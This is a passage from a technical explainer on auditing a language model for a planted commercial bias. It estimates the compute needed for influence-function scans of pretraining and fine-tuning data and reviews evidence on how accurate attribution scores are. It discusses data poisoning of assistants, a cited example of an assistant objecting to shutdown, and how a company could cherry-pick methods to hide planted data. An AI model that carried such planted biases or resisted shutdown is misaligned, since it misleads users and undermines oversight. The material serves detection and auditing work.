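So the scan would miss all 250 planted documents about 92 per cent of the time. The auditor would need to scan about 1.2 per cent of the corpus, or 350 million sequences, to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. That would take about 6,000 GPU-hours. The planted document would also have to score highly enough for someone to read it. A text search for similar wording, which takes little compute, could then find others.

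The odds are much better if the company planted the behaviour during fine-tuning, because fine-tuning sets are far smaller. A set of 3.8 million examples averaging 512 tokens would take about 65 GPU-hours to score in full, so the auditor wouldn't need to sample. An auditor with access to both sets should begin with the fine-tuning data.

### Memory for the curvature

For a layer with M inputs and P outputs, Grosse and colleagues give the ratio of the numbers EK-FAC stores to the layer's weights as

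M/P + P/M + 1.

The ratio of stored numbers to weights is 3 for a square layer and grows as the layer's two dimensions become more unequal. For a 4,096 × 14,336 layer it is about 4.8, with 281 million stored numbers for 59 million weights. The assistant's 96 matrices would need about 27 billion numbers, or 108 gigabytes at four bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and it also has to hold the model. For their largest models, Grosse and colleagues saved memory by dividing the curvature within each layer into smaller blocks, which is a further approximation.

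The auditor can keep the factors on disk and load them one layer at a time, since EK-FAC treats layers separately. This slows the calculation but makes it possible on smaller machines.

### Storing compressed gradients

Saving the candidate gradients for later questions would spare an auditor from recomputing them, but full gradients take up too much storage. One gradient for an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 16 gigabytes at two bytes per number, so 10 million of them would take up 160 million gigabytes. Grosse and colleagues add that reading such large gradients back from disk is slower than recomputing them.

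A program can save some space without losing information by storing two lists, a layer's inputs and its output gradients at each token, instead of multiplying them into a full gradient. The *dattri-LLM* library chooses between the two forms for each layer and operation. For a 512-token text and a 4,096 × 14,336 layer, the lists contain 9.4 million numbers, about a sixth as many as the full gradient. Storing the lists for 10 million candidates would still take millions of gigabytes.

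Most of the saving has to come from random projection. The program multiplies each gradient by a fixed matrix of random numbers, which turns billions of entries into a much shorter list, here called a sketch. The dot product of two sketches is close to the dot product of the original gradients. With a standard random projection to k numbers, the error is typically about 1/√k of the product of the two gradients' lengths, or 0.4 per cent for k = 65,536. This error is too small to hide a near-copy of the query, but it could hide a text whose gradient is only faintly similar to the query's.

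A sketch of 65,536 two-byte numbers takes up 131 kilobytes, so 10 million sketches take up 1.3 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. If all 15 trillion tokens were divided into 512-token texts, with one sketch per text, the sketches would take up about 3,800 terabytes.

Methods for building sketches like these differ mainly in how they project the gradient. TRAK, from 2023, flattens the gradient into one long list and multiplies it by a single random matrix. Reducing the gradient of one 4,096 × 14,336 layer to 4,096 numbers this way would take a dense matrix with 240 billion entries. LoGra uses two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for its outputs. With 64 rows each, they also produce 4,096 numbers but have only 1.2 million entries in total. TrackStar also projects with two matrices, and it rescales the gradients using statistics from the training optimiser. GraSS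 discards most of a gradient's entries before projecting the rest.

Projection also shrinks the curvature matrix, because the program only has to describe curvature in the shorter space. The matrix still has as many rows and columns as the layer's sketch has numbers. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) put the practical limit at about 100,000 numbers per layer in *LoRIF*. They found that longer sketches gave better attribution, so users had to trade accuracy against storage.

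Li and colleagues also found that reading the sketches from disk had become the main delay. In a test with 233,000 training examples and 1,000 queries, LoGra took 211 seconds, 96 per cent of it spent loading gradients. They cut the time to 11 seconds by storing each layer's sketch as the product of one column and one row, and then to 7 seconds by approximating the curvature by its largest directions. They then built a reusable index for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus model over 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces a model's loss of safety back to its training data, uses the same storage format and needs 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024.

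An index of saved gradients saves computation only if the auditor reuses it. The Bergson library, which Quirke and colleagues describe, can either save gradients to disk or score each candidate immediately and keep only the score. Immediate scoring needs very little storage and no lossy compression, but the auditor has to choose the queries beforehand. An index would suit an investigation of the assistant better, because finding one suspicious document is likely to lead to new queries. The auditor still has to compute every candidate's gradient once to build the index.

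### Measured speeds

*dattri-LLM* compared its library with LogIX, Kronfluence and Bergson on four Nvidia H200 GPUs, using Qwen models with 0.5 to 110 billion parameters. LogIX is a library for LoGra, and Kronfluence implements K-FAC and EK-FAC at full size. Each run scored 512 sequences of 512 tokens. The results below are for EK-FAC on the 3-billion-parameter model, the largest that all four libraries could handle in the speed test. Bergson and Kronfluence ran without compressing their curvature factors.

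| Library | Curvature factors | Sequences per second, four GPUs | Memory when processing one sequence at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| *dattri-LLM* | Compressed | 116 | 12.9 GB |
| LogIX | Compressed | 25.6 | 8.2 GB |
| Bergson | Full size | 1 | 90.8 GB |
| Kronfluence | Full size | 1 | 73.7 GB |

The hundredfold gap between the top and bottom rows comes mostly from compression and the short workload. The timings include fitting the curvature, which takes a fixed amount of time. With only 512 candidates, that step accounts for most of the running time of the full-size methods. On a 7-billion-parameter model, Bergson processed about 40 sequences per second with plain dot products and only 0.5 with EK-FAC. Scaling its EK-FAC time up to 10 million sequences would therefore greatly overstate how long a real scan takes.

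A smaller test gives a fairer comparison because all the libraries used full-size gradients. On a 410-million-parameter model with one A40 GPU, EK-FAC took 223 seconds in *dattri-LLM*, 278 in Bergson and 347 in Kronfluence. Raising the number of queries from 1 to 16 added only 7 seconds to *dattri-LLM*'s time, as one would expect if processing the candidates takes up most of it.

Judging by these measurements, the estimate of 170 GPU-hours for the assistant looks realistic for well-optimised software on recent hardware. With compressed EK-FAC, *dattri-LLM* processed 84 sequences per second on the 7.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the closest in size to the assistant. At that rate, the four GPUs would take about 33 hours to process 10 million sequences, or 130 GPU-hours. The same scan would take about 2,000 GPU-hours on the 110-billion-parameter model.

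Less optimised software can take far longer. At Wu and colleagues' speed, scoring 10 million candidates would take more than 10,000 GPU-hours for a single query. Their code and GPUs were older, and they scored candidates separately for each query.

Full-size EK-FAC still takes a lot of time and memory, even in the faster library. In another *dattri-LLM* test on OLMo-3-7B, scoring 512 short sequences for 64 queries took 57 minutes with full-size factors and about 2 minutes with compressed ones. The compressed version also needed 40 gigabytes of memory instead of 139, but its scores were less accurate. The experiments in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) took 2,426 GPU-hours. EK-FAC jobs used 820 of those hours, although they covered only three methods and part of the largest setting. For every gradient method in that study, computation grew roughly in proportion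 to the number of candidates.

### Avoiding a gradient for every text

Some recent methods try to avoid computing full candidate gradients. *GRASP* (Min, Chen and Li, 2026) uses only the model's final layer. It combines the layer's input with the error in the predicted next token, both of which are available after a forward pass. On a 50-million-parameter model and a pool of 10 billion tokens, GRASP took 0.27 days to prepare, compared with 2.2 days for TRAK. It stored 384 numbers per example, compared with TRAK's 640, and then scored 100,000 subsets of the data in 5 seconds.

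GRASP estimates the effect of keeping or removing a whole group of texts, and allows for overlap between them. This could suit the suspected assistant, because several hundred near-identical conversations might matter more together than any one of them alone. But a 50-million-parameter model is 160 times smaller than the assistant. A method based on the final layer may also miss influence through earlier layers.

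Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) reverse the calculation in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*. Their method, DABGO, trains one copy of the model for ten steps towards the query text and another for ten steps away from it. It then measures how much each training example's loss differs between the two copies, and ranks the examples with the largest differences as most influential.

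Measuring a loss takes only a forward pass, which uses 2 operations per parameter per token, compared with 6 for computing a gradient. DABGO makes two forward passes over the corpus, so scoring one query takes about two-thirds as much computation as a gradient scan. For the assistant's full corpus, that would still be about 330,000 GPU-hours. Each new query requires its own pair of altered models and another two passes, whereas a batched gradient scan can score a hundred queries at once. Berdoz and colleagues tested the method on small models trained on up to 230 million tokens, and acknowledge that two passes would be impractical for industrial models.

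### Prices for different auditors

The prices assume that renting a GPU costs $3 an hour, though market rates vary. The table covers one batched scan of the 8-billion-parameter assistant and excludes fitting the curvature, which takes 10 GPU-hours, or $30.

| Candidate set | Tokens | GPU-hours | Rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 texts chosen by keyword | 5.1 million | 0.17 | $0.50 |
| Fine-tuning set of 3.8 million examples | 1.9 billion | 65 | $200 |
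| 10 million random sequences | 5.1 billion | 170 | $510 |
| 350 million random sequences | 180 billion | 6,000 | $18,000 |
| Whole corpus | 15 trillion | 500,000 | $1.5 million |

A university group may already own suitable hardware. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) used eight RTX A6000 GPUs, with 48 gigabytes of memory each, for experiments on a pool of about 270,000 fine-tuning examples. With compressed gradients already stored, selecting examples for another target took only 0.07 GPU-hours, or about four minutes on one GPU. If each of those GPUs ran at a sixth of the speed assumed here, a group with eight could scan 10 million sequences on the assistant in a little over five days. The group would need compressed factors, because the full-size ones wouldn't fit in one GPU's memory.

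A small nonprofit would probably rent hardware. It could score the whole fine-tuning set and 10 million pretraining sequences for less than $1,000, even after a failed run or two. The 350-million-sequence scan would need a grant or a large part of its annual budget, and it could not afford to scan the full corpus. Paying an engineer to set up the software and interpret the results would probably cost more than the smaller scans.

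A user with a 24-gigabyte gaming GPU would struggle to run EK-FAC on the assistant. The weights alone take up 16 gigabytes, and *dattri-LLM* needed 28.5 gigabytes for a slightly smaller model, even with compressed factors. A 3-billion-parameter model would fit, since the same library needed only 12.9 gigabytes for one. For the assistant, the user could rent a larger GPU for a day, fit the curvature for about $30 and then score 10,000 keyword matches for 50 cents. If another group had already fitted the curvature, it could share the file and save the user most of that cost.

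## What the scores measure and how accurate they are

Even if the cloud-storage company hands over its corpus and the auditor can score the actual training texts, an influence score measures how sensitive the finished model is to a text, not what the text did during training. In large models, influence functions often find texts that are clearly related to the query, but they have been much worse at predicting what happens when someone retrains the model without certain texts.

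### Contribution and sensitivity

An example's contribution is what it did to the model during the training that actually took place. Someone with enough checkpoints can estimate it by adding up the changes in the answer at each step that used the example. Someone who can rerun the training can leave the example out instead:

contribution(z_m) = f(θ trained on D) − f(θ trained on D without z_m).

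D is the training set and f is the log-probability of the query's answer. Sensitivity is how much the finished model would change if somebody trained it a little more with or without the example.

Suppose a single parameter, w, sets the log-odds that the assistant recommends the company's storage. Before fine-tuning, w is −4, so the probability of a recommendation is 1.8 per cent. The company then trains the model, one conversation at a time, on 1,000 identical conversations that end in the recommendation. With a step size of 1, each conversation raises w by one minus the current probability, so the first raises it by 0.98. By the end, w is about 6.9, the probability is 99.9 per cent, and another copy would raise w by 0.001. The first conversation therefore raised w almost a thousand times as much as the same text would now.

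Leaving out the first conversation and retraining would also lower w by only 0.001, because the model would learn the same thing from the other 999. So the two ways of measuring contribution can give very different results when the training data are repetitive. Tracing assigns most of the credit to the earliest copies, while leave-one-out retraining assigns almost none to any of them.

Removing all 1,000 conversations would return w to −4, a drop of 10.9, but adding up their individual leave-one-out effects predicts a drop of only about 1. An auditor looking for several hundred near-identical conversations could have the same problem, because each might score low even if together they caused the whole bias. It would be sensible to look for clusters of similar texts with modest scores as well as reading the highest-scoring texts.

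### Further training as a gold standard

For someone with only the final model, who can measure only sensitivity, Wei and colleagues propose further training as the gold standard. Starting from the finished parameters, they train one copy of the model on the full training set and another on the same set without z_m, then compare the answers:

sensitivity(z_m) = E[f(θ after more training on D) − f(θ after more training on D without z_m)].

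They need the first copy because further training usually changes the model, even when it uses the full training set. E is an average over random orderings of the data, because the order also affects the result. Wei and colleagues averaged over 100 orderings, although 10 or 20 gave most of the benefit.

Doing this for every example would take far too long. Wei and colleagues show that the common gradient methods approximate it. The plain dot product is a first-order method, which assumes the gradient stays the same as training continues. Influence functions also use the curvature, so they account for changes in the gradient.

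The earlier model y = wx shows the difference. Training on (1, 3) and (3, 5) gave it w = 1.8. Suppose the auditor removes (1, 3) and keeps training on (3, 5) with a step size of 0.01.

| Further steps | Actual change in w | First-order prediction | Influence-function prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.012 | −0.012 | −0.12 |
| 10 | −0.081 | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| 50 | −0.132 | −0.60 | −0.12 |

The first-order prediction is exact for one step and then overshoots, because the gradient shrinks as w approaches its new minimum. The influence function estimates where that minimum is, so its predictions are poor at first and become accurate as w gets close to it.

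Wei and colleagues found a related pattern in trained networks, using four tabular datasets, the CIFAR-10 collection of small images and the SST-2 collection of sentences labelled by sentiment. For each dataset, they left out 50 or 100 training examples in turn, trained the network further, and compared the results with the scores from eight gradient methods. The plain dot product had some of the highest agreement at first, but its agreement fell as training continued. Agreement for influence functions was steadier and sometimes rose, but it never reached the first-order methods' peak. EK-FAC matched or beat an iterative solver on three of the six datasets and did worse on the rest.

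Agreement was much lower on CIFAR-10 and SST-2 than on the tabular data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that the scores on those two datasets may not resemble the effects of further training at all. This is discouraging for an auditor because SST-2 was the only test on text and used a fine-tuned language model, BERT. Researchers also haven't agreed on how much further training to use, and the choice partly determines which method looks best.

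### The response function behind EK-FAC

Grosse and colleagues checked EK-FAC against a different target, the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. It gives the parameters θ that minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ D(h(θ, xᵢ), h(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z_m; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

Here h(θ, x) is the model's output for input x, and θˢ denotes the finished model's parameters. The first term penalises any change in the model's outputs on its training inputs. The second term pushes the model to fit z_m better when ε is positive, and the third is the damping penalty.

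D (here a distance, not the training set) is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far apart two outputs are using the shape of the loss function:

D(y, yˢ) = L(y) − L(yˢ) − ∇L(yˢ)ᵀ(y − yˢ).

For a language model, this is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the new predictions differ from the old ones. The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if it were adjusted to fit z_m slightly better while keeping its other predictions close to the current ones. At ε = 0, the solution changes at the rate −(G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z_m; θˢ), which is the damped formula that EK-FAC approximates. This result does not require training to have reached a minimum.

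To test EK-FAC, Grosse and colleagues optimised this objective directly for small networks, using 500 training examples from each dataset. They repeated the test less exactly on an 810-million-parameter language model with five queries. EK-FAC's scores correlated with the results more strongly than plain dot products did, and about as strongly as scores from a much slower iterative solver.

This result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of Wei and colleagues, whose first-order methods did best after a little further training, because the two tests use different targets. The PBRF lets the parameters settle under the new objective, so curvature matters a great deal, and it has the same damping term as EK-FAC. Good agreement with it shows that EK-FAC computes the damped formula well. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test whether the formula captures what an auditor wants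 to know. They expect it to miss large reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits inside the network.

### Predicting the effect of retraining

Researchers usually test attribution scores against real training with the linear datamodelling score, or LDS. They retrain the model on many random subsets of its data and measure the loss on a query each time. They also predict each loss by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance.

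EK-FAC has done poorly on this test with language models. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) repeatedly fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on instruction data, leaving out a different random 1 per cent of the data each time. Neither EK-FAC nor TRAK predicted the losses better than chance. For a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, existing methods reached a correlation of only 0.25. EK-FAC's predictions were also off by a factor of ten or more, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them before plotting.

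Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia model 100 times, each time on a random half of the same 4,096 Wikipedia sequences. EK-FAC scored 0.221 and the plain dot product 0.198. Their own method, the Bayesian influence function, makes many small random changes to the trained model's parameters and measures how closely the loss on a training example rises and falls with the loss on the query. It scored 0.110. The standard deviations were all above 0.1, so the gap between EK-FAC and the dot product is weak evidence that EK-FAC is better.

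One defence of influence functions is that retraining is the wrong test. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier work by Bae and others, who traced most of the error to training that stops early and to networks with many equally good solutions. On this view, influence functions approximate the PBRF, not the effect of retraining. That helps explain the low correlations, but it doesn't help an auditor much. An auditor who wants to know whether the company's conversations caused the bias is asking about their contribution, which is what retraining without them would test.

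Randomness is another possible excuse. Training twice on the same data can produce two different models, and no attribution method can predict the part of the difference that comes from chance. As Ilyas and Engstrom write it, the expected squared error of a prediction f̂ is

(f̂ − E[f])² + Var(f).

The method can reduce only the first term. The second term can matter a lot, as Kreer and colleagues found when they repeated their image experiments with five random seeds. EK-FAC and the Bayesian method got similar scores within each seed, but the scores varied widely between seeds. They concluded that either the LDS is an unreliable measure or influence functions don't capture the true effect of individual examples.

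The Gemma-2B result makes random variation between training runs a less convincing explanation for EK-FAC's poor predictions. Ilyas and Engstrom removed that variation by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, and EK-FAC still did no better than chance. However, EK-FAC wasn't designed to predict one particular run, which is harder than predicting the average of many.

### Near-exact attribution from the full training run

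In the same experiments, Ilyas and Engstrom's own method, MAGIC, reached a correlation of 0.96 on the image classifier and 0.97 on Gemma-2B. It works backwards through the whole training run:

1. At the end of training, compute how the answer depends on the finished parameters.
2. Load the parameters, optimiser state and batch of data from the previous step.
3. Compute how much each example in that batch affected the answer through that step.
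4. Pass the remaining dependence back one more step, and repeat until the start of training.

Adding up the effects from every step gives the exact rate at which the answer changes with each example's weight. MAGIC doesn't assume that training reached a minimum or use an approximate curvature matrix. Its success suggests that the idea of an influence function is sound in these settings, and that the problem is estimating influence from the final parameters alone.

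MAGIC still makes a linear prediction from that rate, so its accuracy fell as Ilyas and Engstrom removed more of the training data, up to 20 per cent of it. It would also fail on the 1,000 identical conversations. The exact rate for each is about 0.001, so MAGIC would predict that removing all of them lowers w by about 1, when the true drop is 10.9. The tests removed random examples, and the effect of that is easier to predict than the effect of removing a block of texts that all teach the same behaviour.

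The method needs the complete training set in its original order, the starting parameters, the optimiser settings and the ability to rerun training exactly. Each query takes three to five times as much computation as the training run. Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a slight change in the examples' weights must only slightly change the gradient with respect to those weights. Many standard training recipes don't meet this condition, and finding a variant that does can take work. Ilyas and Engstrom's simplest workaround treats the model after a few hundred training steps as the starting point, which leaves the earlier data out of the attribution.

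An auditor could therefore have everything the company used to train the assistant and still be unable to apply MAGIC, because the training recipe was unsuitable. The Gemma-2B experiment also trained only a small set of added weights, so it's unclear how well MAGIC would work for full fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter model.

### Deleting and rewriting influential examples

Another way to test a ranking is to change the training data according to it. Luo and colleagues used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that should most encourage or discourage a behaviour. They deleted these examples or doubled their weight, changing 2.5 per cent of the data at a time, then retrained from the same base model with the data in the same order.

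Luo and colleagues found that the effects on the main behaviour they studied, admitting that a question has no reliable answer, were weak and sometimes in the wrong direction in all four models. Trying other weights didn't help. They also cite two other recent studies in which examples chosen by influence had little advantage over random ones.

They then kept the same prompts but rewrote the responses to teach either the behaviour or its opposite. This changed the model's behaviour in the intended direction by a large amount, and by more than rewriting random examples did. They repeated the experiment for refusals of harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter OLMo2 model. The table gives its scores on the HarmBench safety test. Higher scores are safer, and the unmodified model scored 0.841.

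| Change to the selected examples | Predicted to encourage refusal | Predicted to discourage refusal | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Weight doubled | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Responses rewritten to oppose refusal | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |
| Responses rewritten to encourage refusal | 0.859 | 0.838 | 0.844 |

Doubling the weight of the examples expected to discourage refusal gave a higher score than doubling the weight of those expected to encourage it. But rewriting the examples expected to encourage refusal so that they opposed it did far more damage than rewriting random examples in the same way.

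This is good evidence that influence rankings have some use, though a fairly narrow one. They seem to identify examples that are relevant to a behaviour, but not to reliably predict what those examples do. For the first behaviour, Luo and colleagues found unusually many unanswerable questions at both ends of the ranking. One supposedly helpful example was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. A supposedly harmful one was a question about whether two pieces of music were similar, with a confident response.

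Selecting examples by the model's internal activations worked about as well as selecting them by influence when the new responses opposed the behaviour, but much less well when the responses encouraged it. So influence improves on a simpler search for relevant examples for at least some purposes.

For the storage query, a high score would be a good reason to read a conversation. It would be much weaker evidence that deleting the conversation would reduce the bias, and the auditor shouldn't rely on the sign of the score alone.

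### How thinly influence is spread

Deleting a small set of examples may also have little effect because most behaviours come from many texts. In Grosse and colleagues' 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 per cent of sequences accounted for 12 to 52 per cent of the total positive influence, depending on the query. They call this measure very crude because it ignores negative scores, and they suspect that it understates how concentrated the influence is.

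The small scores also led the researchers to conclude that the model had learned these answers from many examples together. On their scale, a score of 1 means that adding one copy of a sequence would raise the log-probability of the whole completion by 1, multiplying its probability by about 2.7. Scores above 0.1 were rare in the 52-billion-parameter model, and none of the eight queries they plotted had a sequence above 1. Learning a completion takes a much larger increase in log-probability.

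An auditor shouldn't expect one document to explain the storage recommendation, and failing to find one wouldn't clear the company of planting it. A planted behaviour could depend on fewer documents than the ordinary behaviours in these tests, but if those documents were hundreds of similar conversations, each could still have a low score.

Some other patterns in Grosse and colleagues' results affect how an auditor should read a ranking:

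- **Model size.** One query came from an assistant that objected to being shut down. In the 810-million-parameter model, the top 20 sequences shared short strings of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequence was a scene from a novel in which a ship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. The 8-billion-parameter assistant might fall somewhere between the two.
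- **Word order.** Sequences had significant influence only when phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the completion. A text that praised the company's storage first and mentioned law firms afterwards might therefore score close to zero.
- **Concentrated tokens.** Sequences whose influence came from just a few tokens often looked irrelevant, so Grosse and colleagues usually filtered them out. They couldn't tell whether these were errors. An auditor should probably keep them, since a secret trigger could produce exactly this pattern.

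### Tests with known answers

Researchers often judge a ranking by reading the top results, which is a weak test when nobody knows the right answer. Kreer and colleagues did this for the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using 400 sequences from its training corpus and a query in which an assistant described its objectives. Neither EK-FAC nor the Bayesian method produced top results that made obvious sense. Kreer and colleagues suggest the model was too small and the candidates too few. A sample of 400 sequences from such a large corpus may well have contained nothing relevant, so this result is only weak evidence against either method.

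EK-FAC sometimes gave different results when run again with the same settings. The suspected cause is the randomly drawn labels used to fit the curvature. An auditor could check for this by fitting the curvature several times and seeing whether the same texts rank near the top each time.

In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier invented 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles so that they would know the correct source of each answer. They also wrote decoys that covered the same topic but left out the fact needed to answer the question, to catch methods that match only on topic. Across nine open-weight models, their best method placed the right article among its top ten results 52.2 per cent of the time on average (mean Recall@10), compared with 35.0 per cent for the best ordinary text-retrieval method. Their method is a ranker trained for this task, so it needs examples with known sources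 to learn from.

This benchmark measures which document supports an answer, and a document can support an answer without having caused it. A favourable review of the company's storage would support the assistant's recommendation even if the model had learned the recommendation from fine-tuning conversations. The figures show that even finding a supporting source is hard, but they don't measure how accurate influence functions are.

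The choice of method can also change the result. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared twelve methods on 35 fine-tuned models, scoring 1,000 documents for each. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal activations, separate text-embedding models or shared words. Agreement between these families was low. Even within the gradient family, the rank correlation between dot products and scores that used the Hessian was negligible.

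Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two documents another method would rank higher. Dot products and Hessian-based scores did well on this test even though their correlation was negligible. This may be because the test fits a separate relationship for each query and allows it to run in either direction, so a reversed ranking also counts as predictable. If the two methods ranked documents in the same order for some queries and in reverse order for others, their correlations would average out near zero, and auditors would have another reason not to trust the sign of a score.

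The researchers measured only how much the methods agree, so their results don't show which method is right. They warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim. The storage company could try several and publish the results of the one that made its fine-tuning data look harmless. An auditor could be tempted to choose the one that made the data look harmful, and would be more credible if they announced the method and queries before seeing any scores.

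### Fine-tuning and pretraining data

None of these studies tests the same method on both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data of one model, so none directly measures whether accuracy differs between the two. Fine-tuning has more evidence because it is practical to repeat. All the retraining tests on language models described here involved fine-tuning, and EK-FAC's results in them ranged from chance to a weak correlation. The evidence on pretraining data is mainly the PBRF comparison on the 810-million-parameter model and researchers' own reading of the top results.

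Scores probably measure contribution less accurately for pretraining data than for fine-tuning data. Pretraining starts from random parameters and changes the model enormously, and later text can reinforce or overwrite what the model learned from an early document. A calculation at the final parameters can't recover that history. Fine-tuning starts from a working model and comes last, so the finished model is closer to the one that processed those examples. EK-FAC can still be inaccurate for fine-tuning data, as the poor results on Gemma-2B show.

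An auditor who has the base model, the fine-tuning set and the recipe can check an attribution to fine-tuning data by retraining. They could use influence scores to find a suspicious group of conversations, then fine-tune again without the whole group. For comparison, they should also fine-tune without an equal number of random conversations, and repeat both runs with different seeds. If the recommendation disappeared only when the suspicious group was missing, that would be much stronger evidence than any score. The same check on pretraining data would mean repeating the original training run.

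## What a score can mean when the corpus is withheld

With only the weights, an auditor has no fine-tuning conversations to remove, and so can't check an attribution by retraining. It is tempting to conclude that attribution is then impossible, and the argument for this is short:

1. Attribution assigns scores to training examples.
2. The auditor has none of the training examples.
3. So the auditor has nothing to score.

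Zhang and colleagues, who studied attribution under limited access, left this case out for much the same reason. They wrote that missing data would "break the data attribution task definition", and that researchers without the data more commonly use membership inference, which tests whether a particular text was in a model's training set.

An auditor who doesn't have a training example cannot measure what it contributed during training. The auditor can still compute the model's sensitivity to other texts, because the influence formula works on any text, whether or not the model was trained on it. A sensitivity score therefore doesn't show that a text contributed to the model.

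### Scoring text the model never saw

Zhang and colleagues define attribution only for training examples, but the influence formula can also be applied to other examples. Grosse and colleagues use it to ask what would happen if someone added a sequence to the training set. They mention that the sequence might already be there, so the addition would be a second copy, and call this "inessential".

A score on an outside text is therefore well defined as a measure of sensitivity. Suppose the auditor writes a new conversation in which an assistant tells a small law firm to buy the company's storage. The company can't have trained on this conversation, but it would probably still get a high score, because training on it would make the recommendation more likely.

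Zhang and colleagues found that attribution scores could be informative even when they came from a model that had not been trained on the dataset, or had not been trained at all. An informative score therefore can't prove that a model was trained on the text.

Li and colleagues avoided the problem by training every model on their collection of invented articles before asking it any questions. They say this step makes the task training-data attribution. Without it, ranking the same articles would have been an ordinary text search.

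Training on a text can even lower its later score. In the earlier example with 1,000 identical conversations, one more copy would barely change the fine-tuned assistant, but it would have almost a thousand times as much effect on a model that had not been trained on the conversation. An auditor who treated high sensitivity as a sign of training would suspect the wrong model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes a related point for developers, that the examples with the most influence on a model so far are not necessarily the best ones to train it on next.

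### Training examples the auditor may already have

The assistant almost certainly learned from public web pages, and the auditor can download many of the same pages but has no list of which ones the company used. Searching public text or extracting text from the model can supply candidates, but the auditor still needs to know whether each candidate was in the corpus.

An auditor can't tell with certainty from the weights which examples a model was trained on. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) shows that two datasets with no examples in common can lead to the same parameters. Each training step uses the average gradient of a small batch, so someone can search for a different batch with nearly the same average, which the paper calls forging. For example, in the one-parameter model y = wx with loss ½(wx − y)², the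 examples x = 1, y = 3 and x = 2, y = 4.5 both have a gradient of −1 at w = 2, so a training step on either one changes w by the same amount.

Such coincidences are probably rare unless someone looks for them. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) analyses linear regression and one-layer networks, and finds that the examples that can replace a given one form a highly constrained set, even if the match is only approximate. In the one-parameter model, every exact substitute lies on the curve y = 2x + 1/x, and a random point in the plane will almost never fall on it. Influence scores are much easier to match than gradients, though, because each score is a single number.

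Membership inference tests estimate whether a model trained on a particular text. They usually rely on the model's loss, since a model often predicts text it has trained on unusually well. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that such a test can't give convincing evidence about a large production model. An auditor who accuses a developer needs to know how often the test wrongly identifies a text as training data. That requires knowing how the model would treat the text if the developer had left it out, and no outsider can train a version of the model without it.

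Some researchers estimate the error rate from texts written after the model's training ended, which the model can't have seen. Zhang, Das and colleagues object that these texts differ from older ones in other ways, such as the events they mention. The test may therefore detect a text's date rather than its use in training.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*. They compare each suspect text with a set of known unseen texts, then select a group of likely training texts while limiting the proportion of false identifications. The limit is reliable only to the extent that the unseen texts resemble the suspect texts in everything except whether the model trained on them. Such texts would be hard to find for a private file of fine-tuning conversations.

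Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, also found that the tests often misclassify texts similar to a training example as training examples. They describe an auditor presenting such a test in court and the accused company discrediting it by showing how badly it performs on similar texts. The tests could identify a group of similar examples that the model had memorised, but not which of them the developer had used. This would be less damaging in the storage case than in a copyright case, because knowing that the assistant had memorised some conversation of this kind would be useful even if the auditor had the wrong wording.

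Zhang, Das and colleagues accept some kinds of proof that a model trained on a text. One is extracting a long passage from the model, which would be very unlikely if the model had never trained on it. Another is a canary, a random string that somebody adds to a text before publishing it. Suppose a news site puts a random nine-digit number in an article. If the model's loss on that number is among the thousand lowest of the billion possibilities, the chance of that without training on the number is at most one in a million. Watermarks also work, but like canaries, they must be in the text before training. Both therefore help publishers more than an auditor who arrives afterwards and suspects that the model trained on a file that was never public.

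### From a score to an accusation

Suppose the highest-scoring text for the storage query is a glowing review on a public blog. The score suggests that training on the review would strengthen the recommendation. The auditor can check this by training a copy of the model on the review for a few steps and asking the question again.

The auditor needs other evidence to say anything more. The company may never have collected the review. Even if it did, the assistant might have learned the recommendation from other pages. If the review did contribute, it could have been an honest opinion that a crawler picked up. And if someone paid for the review to influence AI models, it could have been a reseller rather than the company.

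| Claim | Does a high score on an outside text support it? | Evidence that would |
|---|---|---|
| More training on this text would make the recommendation more likely | Yes, as far as the method is accurate | A short training run on a copy of the model |
| The assistant is unusually sensitive to this text | Not alone | Lower ranks for the same text in comparable models |
| The company trained the assistant on this text | No | The corpus, or a long passage extracted from the model |
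| This text caused the recommendation | No | Retraining without it |
| Somebody planted the recommendation | No | The training files and records of how people made them |
| The company planted it | No | Evidence of who wrote or ordered the text |

An auditor could fairly report: "Of the 10 million public texts we scored, this review would strengthen the recommendation most." It would be wrong to shorten that to "We traced the recommendation to this review."

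### Some text always ranks first

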